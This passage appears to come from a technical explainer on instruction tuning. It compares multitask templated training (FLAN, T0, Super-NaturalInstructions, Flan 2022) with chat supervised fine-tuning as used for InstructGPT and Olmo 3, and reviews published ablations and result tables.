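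The table also suggests that definitions are useful, since adding a definition to two examples raised the score from 49.3 to 54.3. To test what models learn from definitions, Kung and Peng retrained a 770-million-parameter T5 with the definitions stripped down. For classification tasks they kept only the labels, so a paragraph about finding the sentence that makes a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most other tasks they deleted the definition entirely. These models did almost as well as models trained on the full definitions. In a second experiment, they replaced the solved examples in training prompts with ones that had the right format but wrong answers. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, but with 200, models trained with correct answers did slightly better.

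They then compared the tuned model with a baseline that picks a permitted label at random, which got 42.6% of classification items right. Untuned T5 got about 13%, and T5 tuned on a single example per task got 43%. This tuning also raised the share of answers in a valid format from 27% to 97%, so most of the 30-point gain could have come from learning to answer in the right format and then guessing. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, which guessing doesn't explain.

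Kung and Peng's two experiments with altered instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because each changed only part of the prompt. The model still had two correct examples when they removed the definition, and it still had the full definition when they falsified the training examples. Their test on T0's data is stronger evidence because T0's prompts contain no solved examples. A 3-billion-parameter T0 trained and tested on stripped prompts scored 60.7, compared with 61.9 on the original prompts.

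Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, ran similar experiments on the same benchmark with three models of different sizes, again keeping two examples in the prompt. On held-out validation tasks, removing the definition lowered scores by 1.5 points for BART (about 400 million parameters), 4.0 points for the 770-million-parameter T5 and 9.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter T5. Much of the largest model's drop came from losing information about the labels. It scored 53.6 with full definitions, 44.3 with none, and 53.2 with only a few keywords about the task and its list of labels. On tasks with free-text answers, though, scores were two points higher with the full definition than with the keywords.

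Kung and Peng are probably right that small models rely heavily on the labels and the form of the answer. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, lost about three points when they simplified the definitions. FLAN, which was roughly 20 times as large, averaged eight points more with instructions than with dataset names. Together with the trend that Yin and colleagues found, this suggests that larger models benefit more from the wording of instructions. But neither team repeated its experiments on a model of FLAN's size, and the FLAN comparison used different tasks and prompts, so the effect of size is still a conjecture.

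### The Flan 2022 Collection

Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google introduced the models Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM in October 2022. Longpre and colleagues released the training data the following February, under the name Flan 2022. It merges the original FLAN data (now called Flan 2021), Super-NaturalInstructions and the public prompt pool behind T0, and adds dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks. By their count, it has 1,836 tasks.

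The collection also mixes zero-shot and few-shot prompts with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for an explanation along with the answer. Most earlier collections had used a single format, and Longpre and colleagues expected a trade-off between formats, especially in small models.

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, they tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL on the full mixture and on versions with one component removed. They also tuned it on the older collections. The "seen tasks" column is an average over eight question-answering and NLI datasets in the Flan 2022 training mixture. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 tasks on which an earlier PaLM model had scored below human raters.

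| Training data | Seen tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BBH, zero-shot | BBH, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| – without few-shot templates | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| – without input inversion | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| – without balancing | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
| – without chain-of-thought | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 30.0 |
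| Flan 2021 | 68.4 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| T0's prompt pool | 70.5 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50.3 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Removing few-shot templates lowered the few-shot MMLU score by almost 14 points, as expected. More surprisingly, it also lowered the zero-shot score by three points. Longpre and colleagues concluded that mixing formats helps in every setting, but their table has exceptions, such as zero-shot BBH, where the score was slightly higher without few-shot templates (27.6 against 26.2).

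Input inversion raised zero-shot MMLU scores by almost nine points but made no difference to zero-shot scores on seen tasks. The three older collections already contained inverted tasks, so the researchers created new ones only for the remaining data, at a rate of three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones. In an inverted task, a model might have to reconstruct the earlier turns of a conversation or write the programming question that a piece of code answers. It isn't obvious why such exercises should help so much with multiple-choice exams. The table has only one score per cell and no measure of variation between training runs, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

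Balancing means deciding how much of the training each source gets. FLAN's cap on dataset size can't do this by itself, because a collection with more tasks still gets a larger share. In the data that Iyer and colleagues assembled, Super-NaturalInstructions would have supplied 71% of the training examples and FLAN only 5%. When they cut Super-NaturalInstructions to 25% and raised FLAN to 35%, the zero-shot score on FLAN's held-out tasks rose from 79.2 to 86.8, while the score on Super-NaturalInstructions' held-out tasks hardly changed. In Flan 2022, Super-NaturalInstructions accounts for most of the tasks but about a quarter of the mixture. Removing balancing lowered the zero-shot MMLU score by five points. The exact weights may matter less than this drop suggests, since in a separate experiment T5-XL scored 47.3 on MMLU with all sources weighted equally and 48.1 with tuned weights.

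Among the older collections, Super-NaturalInstructions had by far the most tasks but did worst on every measure in the table. The model trained on its long definitions struggled with other people's prompts, much as T0, trained on short prompts, had struggled with the long definitions and coded answers in the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to a collection's value if all the tasks share one format.

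Flan 2022 beat the older collections everywhere except zero-shot BBH, where Flan 2021 scored 28.1 and Flan 2022 26.2. Dividing training among several formats may explain part of the shortfall, since the score recovered somewhat without few-shot templates. The two-point gap could also be noise. On few-shot BBH, Flan 2022 led by 11 points.

Flan-T5 XL also scored slightly higher on zero-shot MMLU (50.3) than the largest OPT-IML model (49.1), which has 175 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues estimated that 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022, so the number of tasks can't explain the result. They suspected that the templates and mixed formats were responsible, though the base models also differ.

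MMLU is an easier test of generalization than the ones used for FLAN and T0. The researchers kept its questions out of training, but the mixture includes other multiple-choice exam questions, such as the science questions in ARC. The model has therefore trained on this kind of task, though not on MMLU's subjects or questions.

### Seen tasks peak early

Longpre and colleagues also tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of the collection, from eight tasks up to the full set. Scores on the seen tasks, which every subset included, peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, while scores on unseen tasks generally kept rising.

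The likely reason is that tasks compete for training steps and model capacity. If every task got an equal share, the eight seen tasks would make up 4% of a 200-task mixture but 0.4% of the full one. At first, related tasks more than compensate for the smaller share. Later additions are less likely to be related but still take up training steps and capacity. Unseen tasks aren't in the mixture, so their share can't shrink, and each addition raises the chance that the mixture contains something similar to them. Larger models peaked later and declined less, which fits this explanation. When Iyer and colleagues tuned a 30-billion-parameter OPT model on up to 1,024 tasks, its scores stayed flat on seen tasks and rose on unseen ones.

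For someone who needs only one task, further fine-tuning easily reverses the decline. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned plain T5 and Flan-T5 on single datasets, including some that were not in the Flan mixture. Flan-T5 reached higher scores and needed fewer training steps.

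## How this differs from supervised fine-tuning of a chat assistant

Like FLAN and T0, supervised fine-tuning for chat (chat SFT) trains a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and answers. The answers are example replies to the kinds of request users make, and this training is the first stage of turning the model into an assistant. Chat SFT uses the same loss as FLAN and T0, so the training code can be identical, but the data and the developers' goals for the model differ.

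InstructGPT, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes its training in three steps. First, contractors wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these replies. Contractors then ranked several model outputs for each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its outputs got higher scores from the reward model. The first step is chat SFT, and the other two are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

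| | Multitask instruction tuning | Chat SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Dataset rows filled into templates | Users' requests, or requests written to resemble them |
| Answers | Labels or reference texts already in the dataset | Replies that people or other models write for the purpose |
| Aim | Accuracy on held-out tasks | Replies that people prefer |
| Usual test | Automatic score against a reference answer | People or models choose between replies |
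| Place in training | At first, the only stage after pretraining | Followed by further stages, such as RLHF |

The difference in aim affected how long OpenAI trained. The model's loss on validation data indicated overfitting after one pass through the demonstrations, which would normally be a reason to stop. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because longer training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

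InstructGPT's data resembled templated data more than the table suggests. Customers submitted only 1,430 of the 12,725 training prompts, and contractors wrote the rest. Contractors often wrote one instruction with several solved examples, and the researchers sampled different sets of those examples to make multiple training items. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers'.

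Chat replies have since become much longer. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives lengths for the preference data (pairs of better and worse replies) used to train Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The better replies average 383 tokens for chat prompts and 68 for FLAN prompts. Language models wrote these replies, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), so the difference doesn't come from short dataset labels. FLAN prompts seem to call for shorter answers.

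Answer length matters because only the answer counts towards the loss, so a one-word answer gives the model very little to learn from. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted examples from FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions by the ratio of answer length to prompt length, split them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens, and tuned a separate model on each. Models tuned on the highest-ratio group best predicted validation answers. Scores from a language model judge showed the same pattern but overlapped heavily, and each result comes from a single training run.

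### One article, two training examples

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town must repair its bridge. In a summarization dataset, the article comes with a reference summary, and a template can be as simple as this one, which Ouyang and colleagues used for testing:

```
{article}

TL;DR:
```

The target is whatever summary the dataset contains. For this invented article, it might be "Inspectors found cracks in the Millbrook bridge. Repairs will take six months."

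Now suppose a user pastes in the same article and writes "Summarize this for a second-grade student", one of the sample requests that OpenAI published. The stored summary no longer fits, so a contractor has to write a new one. The contractor might write "The bridge has cracks in it, so workers are going to fix it. That will take about half a year." OpenAI asked contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

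This reply would score only 25 out of 100 on ROUGE-L against the stored summary. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, here "cracks", "in", "will" and "take". Those four words make up 20% of the reply and 33% of the summary, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. A parent would probably still prefer the reply. A request such as a story about a bear at the beach has no single reference answer to compare with.

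### What people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly. They tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on a sample of T0's largest mixture. For both, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score, which should have helped the models on OpenAI's own test. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%, plus or minus four points in each case.

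InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the data. The comparisons with OpenAI's SFT-only model are more useful for that.

| GPT-3 175B after | Comparisons won against the SFT-only model |
|---|---|
| SFT and RLHF (InstructGPT) | 73.4% |
| Tuning on FLAN data | 29.8% |
| Tuning on T0 data | 26.8% |

The SFT-only model won about 70% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 73% with the T0 model. Ouyang and colleagues called these two models "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which seems too mild given those win rates. A shortage of training data can't explain the result, since the chosen FLAN and T0 models were each trained on 896,000 examples. Templated data did help somewhat. On a seven-point quality scale, both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt.

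Ouyang and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that researchers design public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The other is that public datasets lack variety in their inputs, at least in the kinds that interest users.

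Both explanations are plausible, but the SFT model also had an advantage. Some of its training prompts came from the same service as the test prompts, and the contractors who judged the replies were from the team that wrote the demonstrations. The judges' familiarity with the demonstrations probably wasn't decisive, because separate contractors who had written no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original judges did.

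### What academic tests showed

On academic tasks, however, templated training did better. Tk-Instruct, trained on hundreds of templated tasks, beat the much larger InstructGPT on the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark. In Ouyang and colleagues' own zero-shot results, chat SFT also did little to improve scores on standard datasets.

| Dataset | GPT-3 175B | After SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
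| DROP (reading comprehension) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC (reading comprehension) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| WSC (coreference) | 74.0 | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English (translation) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 34.3 |
| RTE (NLI) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 66.8 |
| SST (sentiment) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 90.0 |

SFT lowered five of the eight scores and raised the other three by less than three points each. Style may explain some of the losses in reading comprehension, where the score measures word overlap with a short reference answer. But scores also fell on WSC and HellaSwag, which are scored differently.

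So each approach did better on its own kind of test. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the broadest instruction-following model would combine both kinds of data, and an experiment in *Olmo 3* supports this. The Olmo 3 team started from a mixture of 100,000 examples, added one source at a time, and tuned the earlier OLMo 2 model on each version. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and AlpacaEval has a language model choose between two replies to a user-style request.

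| Training data | BBH | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 29.5 | 50.0 | 30.1 | 5.8 |
| With FLAN added | 35.0 | 51.9 | 34.7 | 5.8 |
| With WildChat added | 30.7 | 51.9 | 32.2 | 19.2 |

FLAN data raised the BBH score by 5.5 points and did not change the AlpacaEval score. WildChat more than tripled the AlpacaEval score but raised the BBH score by only 1.2 points. Because the base model and the rest of the mixture were the same in this comparison, the results are good evidence that the split in the 2022 results came largely from the data.

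In a larger comparison, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned models with about 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. The conversational or general-purpose datasets UltraChat and Alpaca generally improved scores across 12 benchmarks. FLAN data lowered most scores, except on Natural Questions, which was also in the training data.

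However, Harada and colleagues split FLAN into three narrow subsets, one containing only two reading-comprehension datasets, and tuned on each separately, so they did not test multitask instruction tuning as FLAN's designers practised it. The Olmo experiment added FLAN to a broader mixture. The two results are compatible if templated data is useful as part of a mixture but a small, narrow sample of it is a poor substitute for one. Conversational data did not guarantee success either. LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen requests and replies, produced no substantial gains compared with Alpaca and UltraChat.

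### How much variety a model needs

Experiments with Super-NaturalInstructions and Flan 2022 suggested that models need hundreds of training tasks to do well on new ones. Getting a model to give sensible replies to ordinary requests takes much less training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's 1,030 examples. They also trained a second version on the same replies with the requests deleted. This version won 43% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the normally tuned one, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned model won 2.4%.

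Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining already teaches a model which reply belongs to which request. To check this, they measured how often a model gave a request's real reply a higher probability than a reply to some other request. Untuned Llama-2 did so 80% of the time and the tuned version 77%. On this account, the untuned model ranks matching replies above mismatched ones but gives other kinds of text an even higher probability. Tuning makes replies likely enough for the model to produce them.

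Training on one narrow domain also worked, though less well. The table shows win rates against the model tuned on LIMA.

| Tuned only on | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained to write only poems or only Python could write biographies and recipes when asked. Models trained on chess were the exception and answered almost every request with a list of moves. Llama-2's pretraining text might have contained instruction data, so Hewitt and colleagues also tested OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any, and found similar results.

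These experiments weaken the claim that a model must train on many tasks to follow instructions, if following instructions means giving a relevant answer to a request. They also fit Kung and Peng's finding that much of the benefit of tuning comes from learning the form of an answer. But they don't measure accuracy on held-out tasks. AlpacaEval measures which reply a judge prefers, and a relevant reply can still give the wrong NLI label. Variety mattered even on AlpacaEval, since every single-domain model lost at least about 70% of its comparisons.

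More recent work supports the T0 team's view that varying the wording of prompts helps, separately from varying the tasks. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues trained models on two games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the arithmetic card game General Points. When the instructions changed, models trained on a fixed instruction template kept using the meanings they had learned. Varying the prompts during training largely solved this without reducing performance on the original version. However, two games are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

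### Where templated data is used now

Some open training recipes still include FLAN-style data, often before chat SFT. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes mid-training as a stage between pretraining and post-training, in which a model trains on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate falls. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists FLAN as a sixth of OLMo 2's smallest mid-training mixture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) follows the same recipe for Steerling-8B. Olmo 3 uses FLAN prompts at three stages.

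| Model | Stage | FLAN's share |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Mid-training (50 billion tokens) | 16.6% |
| Olmo 3 | Mid-training (100 billion tokens) | 5.0% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Chat SFT (2.15 million prompts) | 4.2% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Preference tuning (260,000 prompts) | 6.2% |
| Steerling-8B | Mid-training (150 billion tokens) | 4.3% |

Two of these models come from one institute and the third uses that institute's recipe, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is. The Olmo 3 team kept FLAN in mid-training because it improved question answering in small trial runs.

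FLAN's templates turn benchmark datasets into training text, so the collection can contain questions that developers later use for evaluation. The Olmo 3 team found entire validation or test splits in its candidate data and removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples from FLAN and other sources. Scores on DROP and SQuAD fell noticeably after the clean-up. The team notes that the model could have been memorizing answers before, or could have lost useful practice on the same kind of question.

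Mid-training on FLAN also makes "untuned" a less reliable description of a base model. A model trained on billions of tokens of FLAN has already had a form of multitask instruction tuning before any chat SFT. Hewitt and colleagues raised this concern about their own experiments, and noted in 2024 that adding instruction data to pretraining was becoming common.

### One name for two methods

Wei and colleagues used "instruction tuning" to mean training on templated datasets. Ouyang and colleagues called their first step supervised fine-tuning, and discussed FLAN and T0 as research on generalization across tasks. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led people who built instruction-tuning datasets to shift their focus from academic tasks to users' goals. The term "instruction tuning" remained in use for training on the newer data. Hewitt and colleagues define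 it as fine-tuning on a broad range of responses to instructions, and cite Ouyang and colleagues for it.

Later writers often use "instruction tuning" for training on both templated tasks and chat data. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) discusses reformatted academic datasets and everyday chat data under the same heading. *ShapLoRA* (2026) applies the term to T0's converted datasets, InstructGPT's user queries and Alpaca's machine-generated instructions. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) keeps the older sense, using "default instruction tuning" to mean Wei and colleagues' method with 37 of FLAN's tasks.

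The quickest way to tell which sense of "instruction tuning" an author means is to look at the training data. FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions are templated or task-based collections, while WildChat, UltraChat and LIMA consist of conversations or replies to open-ended requests. If the data isn't named, an evaluation based on accuracy on held-out task types suggests the older sense, and one based on win rates between replies suggests chat SFT. For a mixture with both kinds of data, such as Olmo 3's, the reader also needs the proportions.
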